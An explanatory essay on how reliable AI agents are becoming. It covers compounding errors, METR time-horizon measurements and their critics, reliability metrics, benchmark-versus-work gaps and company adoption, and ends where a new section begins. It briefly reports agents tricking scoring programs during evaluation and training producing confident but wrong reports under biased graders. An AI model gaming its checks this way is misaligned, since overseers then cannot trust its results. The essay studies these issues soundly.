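How much checking helps an agent depends on what does the checking. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concludes that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. Sinha and colleagues found that asking models to check their own answers did not fully eliminate self-conditioning, and that taking a majority vote among several answers barely lengthened the tasks they could do. A model that tends to repeat the same mistake will often miss it when checking its own work, so *c* will be much lower than for an independent check.

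Removing past mistakes from the record is another possible remedy. It reduced self-conditioning in Sinha's experiment, where the old answers were of little use. But in Mittal's, shortening the record made success fall faster as tasks got longer, probably because the models lost information they still needed. An agent would have to tell its mistakes apart from what it had learned and discard only the mistakes.

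Compounding errors should therefore matter least in checkable tasks, whose success a program can score automatically. An agent that writes software can run tests after every change, and a proof checker rejects an invalid step at once. No such check exists for a market analysis or a letter to a client, so an error may go unnoticed until someone has acted on it.

An agent can undo a code change that breaks a test, but some errors can't be reversed even if someone notices them, such as emailing the wrong prices to every customer. For unsupervised work, the important number is the rate of errors that do lasting harm before anything catches them. If an agent gets 1% of steps wrong and one in a hundred of those errors does lasting harm, it has a 90% chance of taking 1,000 steps without causing any. Its owner can improve those odds by using backups and test environments, or by requiring a person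 to approve anything irreversible. Requiring approval gives up autonomy, but only at the steps where mistakes do the most harm.

LeCun now puts more weight on a different argument, about how agents choose their actions. In an April 2026 talk, he said that almost no current agents can predict the outcomes of their actions (Brown University, 2026). In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he granted that language models work well for programming and mathematics, where manipulating symbols is a large part of the reasoning. But he said they are "just never going to get there" for everyday tasks that need common sense and planning.

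This argument doesn't depend on the compounding formula. It implies that the error rate has a floor in some kinds of work, whereas the original argument implied that the chance of success falls exponentially with task length in all kinds. It is also harder to test, because most measurements of long tasks come from programming, where LeCun already expects language models to do well.

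## How fast are agents becoming reliable?

Agents are improving faster than they used to on software tasks that a program can score. In its latest update, in November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, down from seven months in its March 2025 report. It is much less clear that agents are becoming reliable. Tests of whether they behave consistently and recognise their own likely failures show only small gains, and researchers have hardly measured success rates of 99% and above, which a lot of unsupervised work needs.

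### How METR builds a time horizon

The suite that METR used for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks that take people between a second and 30 hours. METR pays professionals to do them as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

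METR runs the agent about six times on every task, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program, and check whether it simply ran out of its allowance of text. METR then fits a curve to the results:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

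Because METR fits only *h* and β, the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. In January, METR (2026) warned that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at very long tasks, because the improvement flattens the whole curve. Failures on trivial tasks also flatten it. In a March research note, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which it had not. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

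### From seven months to under four

| Model | When METR reported it | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

METR's original estimate covered models released since 2019, and METR already suspected then that progress had sped up in 2024. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) calculates a doubling time of about four months from a trend line through the Time Horizon 1.1 results. METR published the newest estimates on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) puts the new doubling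 time at roughly 3.6 months. He adds that METR's new suite includes much longer tasks, and cites The Information for the figure of a work week.

A time horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. At the older, seven-month rate, a horizon of one hour in early 2025 would have reached about eight hours by November 2026, or about a fifth of a forty-hour work week.

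This was fast even for people who expected rapid progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she thought this was much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours, although she doubted that METR could build the tasks to measure it. The reported horizon of a work week is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess.

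### Why horizons above 16 hours were unreliable

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing task suite. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, and estimating it requires plenty of tasks that the agent fails. Time Horizon 1.1 had few of these left, since only 19 of its tasks were estimated to take more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time and four of them reliably. With so few failures, the estimate depends heavily on the shape METR assumes for the curve relating success rate to task length. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

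With so few long tasks, a handful can change the result a lot. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the change came from a few machine-learning research tasks. The model could have seen them in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at this type of task, and METR suspects that the drop is just noise from the small number of tasks.

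METR had anticipated this problem in its February progress report (METR, 2026), which noted that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. Long tasks are expensive to time, though, and their lengths are more often guesses. The new suite should make a work-week horizon easier to measure than it would have been in May, but the exact number of hours still deserves little trust.

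### Which parts of the trend survive criticism

METR's figures for how long tasks take people are noisy, but it treats them as exact. By its own estimate, 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates are within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, which makes the best agents' 50% horizons too long. Its rough correction would cut those horizons by about 30%, though the right cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

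The doubling time is much less sensitive to such errors than the horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty about human times and tried several variations of METR's analysis, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Accounting for people's failed attempts made the horizons 28–47% longer, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

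If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every horizon is also twice as long as it should be, but horizons still double at the same rate. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time. For example, METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. Because those people work faster, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would underestimate how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. If the advantage of insiders that Witkin described grows with task length, it would instead lead METR to overestimate the growth.

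Nguyen and Fithian object to the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI models, fitting curves instead of straight lines. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than straight lines did. Most of this improvement in prediction was for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The researchers do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted and rescaled a general measure of ability that does not use hours, it nearly matched METR's chart.

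Agents have improved steadily, but an extra hour of horizon does not always represent the same amount of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian point out that, among tasks longer than the present ones, there may be another range where difficulty barely rises with length. If one-week and ten-week tasks were about equally hard for AI, a slightly better model could have a horizon ten times as long.

A robust doubling time for past AI models also doesn't establish how fast horizons will grow in the future. Moss fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's results, and they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. If horizons start at 40 hours and keep doubling every 3.6 months, they reach about 400 hours in a year. If growth slows back to one doubling every seven months, they reach about 130.

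The 80% horizons are in more doubt than the 50% ones. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves to its data could double them for recent models, and Moss thinks they are wrong by a factor of about ten. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with the companies' own data on real work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures for METR are converted from scores on Epoch AI's index, so the conversion may account for some of the gap.

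### Capability without reliability

A longer horizon means that an agent succeeds more often at tasks of a given length. It doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at the same task tomorrow, or whether its owner could tell in advance which tasks it will fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

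- Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- Robustness is whether the agent copes when a tool fails, a database lists its columns in a new order, or a customer words a request differently.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, such as a ban on deleting data, and how much harm results.

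The researchers, all at Princeton, turned these into twelve measures and applied them to 15 models on two sets of agent tasks. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose markedly but the overall reliability score barely improved. Models from different companies had similar scores. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

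Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of outcomes by taking the agent's success rate *p* on each task and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. Suppose agent A always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, while agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but A scores 1 for consistency and B scores 0. A is more useful because its owner can learn which tasks to give it.

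But an agent that always fails also scores 1. If it improves until it solves each task half the time, its score falls to 0, and at 90% the score is still only 0.64. The robustness measures have a similar problem. They divide accuracy under difficult conditions by accuracy under normal ones, so an agent with accuracies of 40% and 50% gets the same score as one with 72% and 90%. Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures that don't depend on accuracy, so a reliability score can stay flat over two years even if agents come to fail far less often.

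The result still makes it harder to stop checking agents' work. Suppose an agent completes 900 of 1,000 tasks. If its confidence reliably separates the successes from the failures, a person can check only the 100 doubtful cases. If it doesn't, the person has to check all 1,000 to find the same mistakes. Higher accuracy reduces the number of failures, but doesn't by itself make the remaining ones easier to find.

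### What happens when every run has to succeed

A stricter measure, written pass^*k*, counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all of *k* runs. It suits work that an agent repeats, such as handling the same type of refund every day. If the agent succeeds on each run with probability *p* and the runs are independent, it succeeds on all of them with probability *p*^*k*. An agent with a 50% chance on each run would succeed on all four of four runs only about 6% of the time.

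When an agent repeats a task, its runs agree more often than METR's fitted curve predicts. If the curve gave the right chance of success for each task, an agent's runs would all succeed or all fail for about 60% of the combinations of agent and task. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened for 83% of them, so usually an agent either can do a task or can't.

Of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If the success rates in the mixed third are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a rough estimate is that GPT-5 would pass four runs out of four on about 40% of these tasks. With slopes like those METR has fitted, tasks would have to be roughly half to two-thirds as long to bring that back up to 50%. If the runs were independent and β were 1, they would have to be less than a fifth as long. Requiring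 four successes in a row therefore shortens the horizon substantially, but at recent rates of growth, a halved horizon would return to its original length in about four months.

The same agreement between runs makes retries less useful. If runs were independent, an agent with a 50% success rate would solve 94% of tasks at least once in four attempts. With GPT-5's mixture, it would solve about 60%, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always fails.

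### The missing 99% horizon

Many jobs need much higher success rates than those METR reports. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day gets 10 wrong at a 99% success rate and 200 wrong at 80%. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, for practical reasons. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, researchers would need to see it succeed on about 300 independent tasks of similar difficulty without a failure. METR's suite has only 228 tasks, ranging in length from a second to 30 hours. Repeating each task adds little information when the runs mostly agree. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time, and a few broken ones would ruin the result. If the scoring program wrongly rejects correct answers on one task in 50, even a perfect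 agent can't score above 98%.

Extrapolation doesn't solve the problem, because the predictions of competing hazard models differ most at such high success rates. Even with METR's formula alone, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes if β is 1 and about 20 seconds if β is 0.6.

METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the others, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. This is reasonable, but the similarity is weak evidence because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. If the curve's slope, β, stayed constant as agents improved, the 80% and 99% horizons would double whenever the 50% horizon did. METR already sees models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. If these failures continue while agents get much better at hard tasks, the 50% horizon could grow for years while the 99% horizon hardly moves.

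### What a successful run costs

METR's horizons leave out price. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but METR checks that each agent had a large enough allowance of text, and a company may not want to pay for that much. The cost of a success should also rise faster than the length of the task, because a longer run costs more and fails more often. If someone can tell at no cost whether a run succeeded, and each new attempt has the same chance as the last, then

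cost per success = cost of one run / chance of success

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours, and a run costs $5 for each hour that a person would need:

| Task length | One run | One success, METR's curve (β = 1) | One success, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $10 | $12.50 | $12 |
| 8 hours | $40 | $80 | $80 |
| 32 hours | $160 | $800 | $2,560 |

With METR's curve, a task 16 times as long costs 64 times as much to complete. These prices are invented, and the assumption that a run's cost grows in proportion to the time a human needs could be wrong. Cost could grow faster, since an agent that rereads the record of all its earlier steps before each new one processes about four times as much text when the number of steps doubles. Or it could grow more slowly, since Khanal and colleagues found long document tasks that needed only a few actions. Costs can also vary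 between runs of the same task, which is why Rabanser and colleagues count stable costs as part of consistency.

At $800, the 32-hour task would still cost far less than paying a programmer to do it. Checking whether each run succeeded may cost more than the runs themselves. If a reviewer paid $100 an hour needs four hours for each attempt, and 20% of attempts succeed, the reviews add $2,000 to the cost of each success.

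Splitting up the work can make it much cheaper. If the 32-hour task divides cleanly into four 8-hour parts, and the owner can check each part before the agent starts the next, the agent has to repeat only the failed parts. The expected computing cost falls from $800 to $320, and with sixteen 2-hour parts it falls to $200. Cotra thinks long projects tend to divide this way, since most software that takes many people months to build consists of smaller pieces of work. If they all did, agents that could consistently handle 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. She doubts that this will fully work, because people on a large project also rely on a shared understanding that no list of tasks captures. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself be a two-month task.

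## Why do agents do worse at real work than on tests?

Agents do worse at real work partly because jobs lack the complete instructions and automatic scoring of a test, and partly because developers can train agents most effectively on work that a program can score. The gap was still large in late 2026. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them, although the best agents had a 50% time horizon of about a work week on METR's tests. But some of that difference arises because the people in the comparison are much faster at their own jobs than at METR's tasks.

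### What a test leaves out

Suppose the programmer's web shop charges the wrong price for delivering heavy parcels. In a test, the instructions would describe the fault, name the file and explain that hidden tests will check the fix. At work, she gets a message that customers are complaining about delivery. Before she writes the fix, which may be the smallest part of the job, she has to find out which customers are complaining and ask the warehouse what it really charges. She may also learn that the finance department wants to keep the old price until the end of the month.

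METR keeps its tasks self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both agents and people, and warns that they are much "cleaner" than most paid work. Most AI benchmarks have the same features, as Understanding AI points out. METR introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Witkin quotes its list of five differences between METR's tasks and real ones:

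- A program scores every task, which leaves little room for value judgments.
- The agent works alone, with nobody to coordinate with or compete against.
- Few tasks require the agent to use a limited resource economically.
- A single mistake rarely ruins the attempt.
- Nothing much changes unless the agent changes it.

Benchmarks also differ from real work because of how researchers choose tasks. Like most benchmark developers, METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one to two years. This keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but it leaves out work that nobody expects agents to do soon. Scores could therefore rise quickly even if agents made no progress on the omitted work.

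Background knowledge also contributes to the gap, mainly because employees have it, whereas the people METR timed knew as little about the tasks as the agents did. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR therefore compares an agent with a newcomer, while an employer would usually compare it with someone who has done the job for years and is much faster, like the engineers who maintain METR's own code.

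### Messy tasks and unusable code

METR had evidence of the gap from the start. For the 2025 paper, its researchers defined 16 "messiness factors", features that make a task more like real work, and used them to score every task that takes a person at least a minute. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result, because the messier tasks are more realistic. The figure is now out of date, since the best model at the time had only a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about an hour. It also didn't isolate the effect of messiness, because the length of the messy tasks could partly explain the low success rate.

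In summer 2025, METR reported that when agents worked alone on real tasks, their code often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed a manual review. Automatic tests check whether the code does what it should, but a reviewer also checks whether the next programmer will understand it, whether the documentation is right, and whether the change repeats something that already exists elsewhere in the project.

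This result is also old and came from few tasks. More recent evidence is less direct. Chen and Stratton found extra revisions after firms adopted agents, which suggests that reviewers were still catching problems the tests had missed. But the data don't show how often an agent's unaided work was fit to use.

### Paid work and other kinds of task

If longer tasks are harder for agents, agents should succeed less often on better-paid jobs, since pay roughly reflects the hours an engineer needs. But when OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices, it found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. The METR note that discusses this result does not identify a cause. Perhaps clients pay more for urgency, or for work that is tedious for a person and easy for an AI. Human time, on which time horizons are based, may therefore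 be a poor guide to which paid jobs an agent can do.

Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found that they were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking, partly because models saw poorly. In the physical world, METR's note puts the coffee-making horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, at about two minutes. Neither weakness has much to do with judgment. Agents can also struggle with work that a program can easily check, such as filling in a form.

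### Tests of judgment in late 2026

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added open-ended tasks that resemble parts of AI research. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored these evaluations and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

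A year earlier, though, METR had judged models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and by late 2026 it judged those of newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Evidently, METR might not use a design even if it reached the bar.

Both tasks are hard to interpret. The result of zero useful designs would be more informative with a human baseline, since many evaluations that experts draft in an afternoon are presumably useless too. Philosophical arguments have no answer key except other people's ratings, so a model can lose marks for disagreeing with raters who are wrong. When METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release in September, one of its five tasks was LMCA, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that measures judgment by agreement with the raters.

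Faisal notes that there are also few such tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work that is difficult to verify to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who helped develop the reliability measures described earlier, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

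Epoch AI tested this more directly by giving six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, even though these models do very well on Epoch's index of benchmarks. However, a pass-or-fail standard doesn't show how close the models came, and a draft that fails can still save time if an employee can fix it quickly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports gains in long professional work, but similarly describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". This assessment is more credible because a company that sells agents has an incentive to exaggerate their abilities. But Anthropic also has an incentive to understate them, since a model that could replace its researchers would raise safety concerns.

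### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examines the tasks its researchers give to agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

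In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two findings are compatible, because an agent that can do a task that takes a person several days may still need help with many that take several hours.

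The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), is subtitled *The jagged frontier*, a phrase for how uneven AI's abilities are. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. The first two rows below show how often agents completed tasks without anyone stepping in, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The other two rows are rough estimates from METR's curve, with the tasks assumed to be 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

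| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon on real research tasks grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months. That is slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than its original seven. The 80% horizon hardly changed, because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are much less certain than the others because these horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table.

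Changes in what researchers delegated could have distorted the trend. If they learned which tasks suit agents, agents would succeed more often even if the models had not improved. If they gave better agents harder tasks of the same length, the figures would understate the improvement. OpenAI's September report describes researchers delegating higher-level work over time.

Researchers used agents heavily despite the failures. According to The Rundown AI, the median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months with the best agents. An agent that fails more than half the time can evidently still be very valuable where a skilled person can recognise and discard its bad work. Researchers interviewed for the report still complained about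 agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", or plausible but low-quality work.

### How large is the gap?

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the best-known forecasts of AI progress are wrong. He calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons behind these ratios as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, so the extrapolated horizons are roughly nine hours and six hours. Naam also finds that the horizons in AI 2027, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, are more than 110 times as long as those at either company, and that the gap grew between June and October.

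Naam attributes the gap to a selection effect. Researchers can score a test automatically only if its tasks are fairly clear-cut, so benchmarks favour such tasks and leave out messier real work. The 16 minutes for OpenAI is credible, since calculating it from OpenAI's published success rates gives the same figure. But the size of the gap depends heavily on how one measures it. At a 50% success rate, a 40-hour work week is about 18 times OpenAI's 2 hours 15 minutes, well below the ratio of 33.

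The two horizons are also based on different measures of human time. METR has traditionally timed people new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, and such a person is 5 to 18 times as fast as a newcomer, the 18-fold gap shrinks to at most 3.6-fold and could disappear. The 5-to-18 range comes from a small comparison on METR's own code, so it can't establish how much of the gap is real. But it does show that a large gap could arise without agents being much worse at real work.

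Naam discusses three objections from critics. The first is that Epoch's index, which he used to convert benchmark scores into horizons, may be a poor measure. The second is that Anthropic's agents may be well ahead of those at OpenAI and Google, and Naam complains that Anthropic has published less detailed data. The third is that some of the tasks people delegate may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong, whereas a benchmark normally excludes tasks that nobody can do.

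Impossible tasks would lower the 80% horizon a lot. If 15% of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 85% of the time. The October success rates would then imply an 80% horizon of about 33 minutes on the possible tasks, twice the original figure. This would explain part of Naam's gap, but far from all of it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also supports his general conclusion. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI research and development, although agents are automating some components and people remain involved. This is consistent with agents doing well on parts of a job but not on the whole of it. The finding contrasts with METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic, so conditions at one laboratory may not hold at another.

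### Why checkable skills grow fastest

Many researchers attribute the gap to how developers now train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to fix a bug, and three pass the tests. Each pass scores 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.375. In a common version of the method, training weights each attempt by its distance from the average, so it reinforces each success with a weight of 0.625 and discourages each failure with a weight of 0.375. Running the tests takes little computing power, so developers can repeat the process on huge numbers of bugs.

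If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing. This is a particular problem for work that agents do badly. In METR's test, none of the evaluation designs was useful, so a developer who scored them only as useful or useless would have had nothing to reinforce. The developer would need finer grades, which take more judgment to assign.

Graders also make mistakes. Suppose one way of working succeeds more often than another by a margin *d*, and the grader marks each attempt correctly with probability *a*. The difference in the scores is then

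*D* = (2*a* − 1) × *d*

With a perfect grader, *D* equals *d*. With a grader who is right 60% of the time, *D* is a fifth of *d*. If both ways of working succeed about half the time, telling them apart then takes about 25 times as many attempts as with a perfect grader. With a grader who is right 90% of the time, it takes about 1.6 times as many.

Random errors make training more expensive, but more money or faster computers can compensate for them. Systematic errors can't be averaged away, so if graders prefer long and confident reports, more training will produce longer and more confident reports, whether or not they are right. Some work also has very slow feedback. A company may need two years to learn whether it chose the right product, and by then many other things will have affected the result.

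Epoch AI's measurements fit this explanation. Epoch examined whether AI progress had sped up and found an acceleration on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark on which models worked without external tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their training on that kind of work, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with confidence.

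WeirdML is also scored automatically, however, so a checkable answer isn't enough for agents to do well. Developers also have to train for that kind of task. Similarly, in OpenAI's results, agents failed three-quarters of the complex inference tasks, even though a program can measure much of what matters about inference software, such as its speed and whether its output is right. The lack of a checkable reward is probably one of several causes of the gap, along with the difficulty of the tasks, missing background knowledge and what developers choose to work on.

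### Could the gap be permanent?

The lack of a checkable reward is the explanation for agents' failures most likely to remain a limit. Longer training on code can't directly reward good judgment about which code to write. Most of the other differences between tests and jobs look easier to remove. A company can give an agent access to its documents and messages, for example, and developers can build tests with several agents and changing conditions.

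Training on checkable tasks could still improve judgment indirectly, if what a model learns carries over. METR has found exponential trends in other domains similar to the one in software, though at very different levels. Some critics of the original time-horizon paper had expected the trend to hold only for software. The rise in success at OpenAI is further evidence, because it comes from tasks that researchers wanted done rather than from a benchmark. But OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome its classifier could establish, so its figures leave out much of the work for which a reward is hardest to define.

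The best evidence that agents are improving at work that depends on judgment is the rise in METR's ratings of evaluation designs within a year. This evidence covers one kind of task and relies on the opinions of one organisation's staff. Some of OpenAI's researchers have seen a similar change. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in ideas, The Rundown AI reports. These researchers work for the company that sells Codex, and ideas about training are a favourable case for agents because a training run eventually shows whether they work.

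Developers can also pay experts to judge agents' work. METR's staff could tell that the AI-designed evaluations weren't useful, so expert judgment can provide a reward for that task, though it is far more expensive than running a test. If an expert charged $150 to grade each design, 10,000 grades would cost $1.5 million. If the experts were right only 60% of the time, so that they had to grade 25 times as many, the bill would be $37.5 million, which a leading laboratory could afford. Money helps much less when the experts share the same blind spots, or when nobody will know for years who was right. If the gap is permanent anywhere, it will probably be in that kind of work.

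## How far do companies let agents act alone, and what holds them back?

Most companies that use agents still have people approve much of what the agents do. In the most relevant surveys of 2026, between a quarter and a third of respondents let agents make some changes without approval, often only low-risk ones. Companies hold back partly because agents make mistakes, which better models should reduce. They also have concerns, including security and who answers for any damage, that better models would not remove. The two most quoted figures for failure, 95% and 40%, are poor evidence of how far companies let agents act alone or why they hold back.

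### Using AI at all

Official statistics count firms that use any kind of AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses surveyed from December 2025 to May 2026 had used AI in the previous two weeks. A shop owner who asked a chatbot to write an advertisement counts the same as a bank that runs agents all day. Comparisons with older figures exaggerate the growth, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and it now asks about any business function.

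Counting firms also understates AI use, because most firms are tiny. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of firms using AI rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. A count of firms also misses employees who use AI when their firm has not adopted it. Firms mostly used AI to help people with their tasks (66%) and rarely to reduce employment (2%).

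In the European Union, 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024 and about 8% in 2023, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). Judging by firms' plans, AI use will probably grow more slowly in the United States in the near term. TechInformed describes a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared those plans with actual use. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

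### From pilots to production

These figures do not separate agents from other AI. The evidence on agents comes mainly from industry surveys, which are often small and paid for by companies with something to sell. Their results also vary widely. *85% of Enterprises Are Testing AI Agents. Only 5% Are Running Them* (Ellison, 2026) cites data from the network equipment maker Cisco, in which 85% of large companies were piloting agents and 5% had them in production, meaning that staff or customers relied on them. In Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026*, 50% of agent projects were in production for limited uses and another 23% were in production across the whole company.

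Part of the conflict comes from counting companies in some cases and projects in others. If ten companies each have one pilot and an eleventh has twenty agents in production, only 9% of the companies have agents in production, but 67% of the projects are in production. The results also depend on which tools count as agents. Fewer than 10% of respondents to a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey had agents beyond the pilot stage, but *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) points out that McKinsey left out off-the-shelf tools. A company whose programmers all used Claude Code might not have counted.

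*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study led by Melissa Pan, draws on interviews with the developers of 20 systems and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had deployed systems. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate its work. Developers named reliability as their biggest challenge.

Such short runs make sense if errors compound, because a person who checks the work every ten steps can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. The study describes agents of 2025, though, and today's models could probably take more steps between checks.

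### Acting without approval

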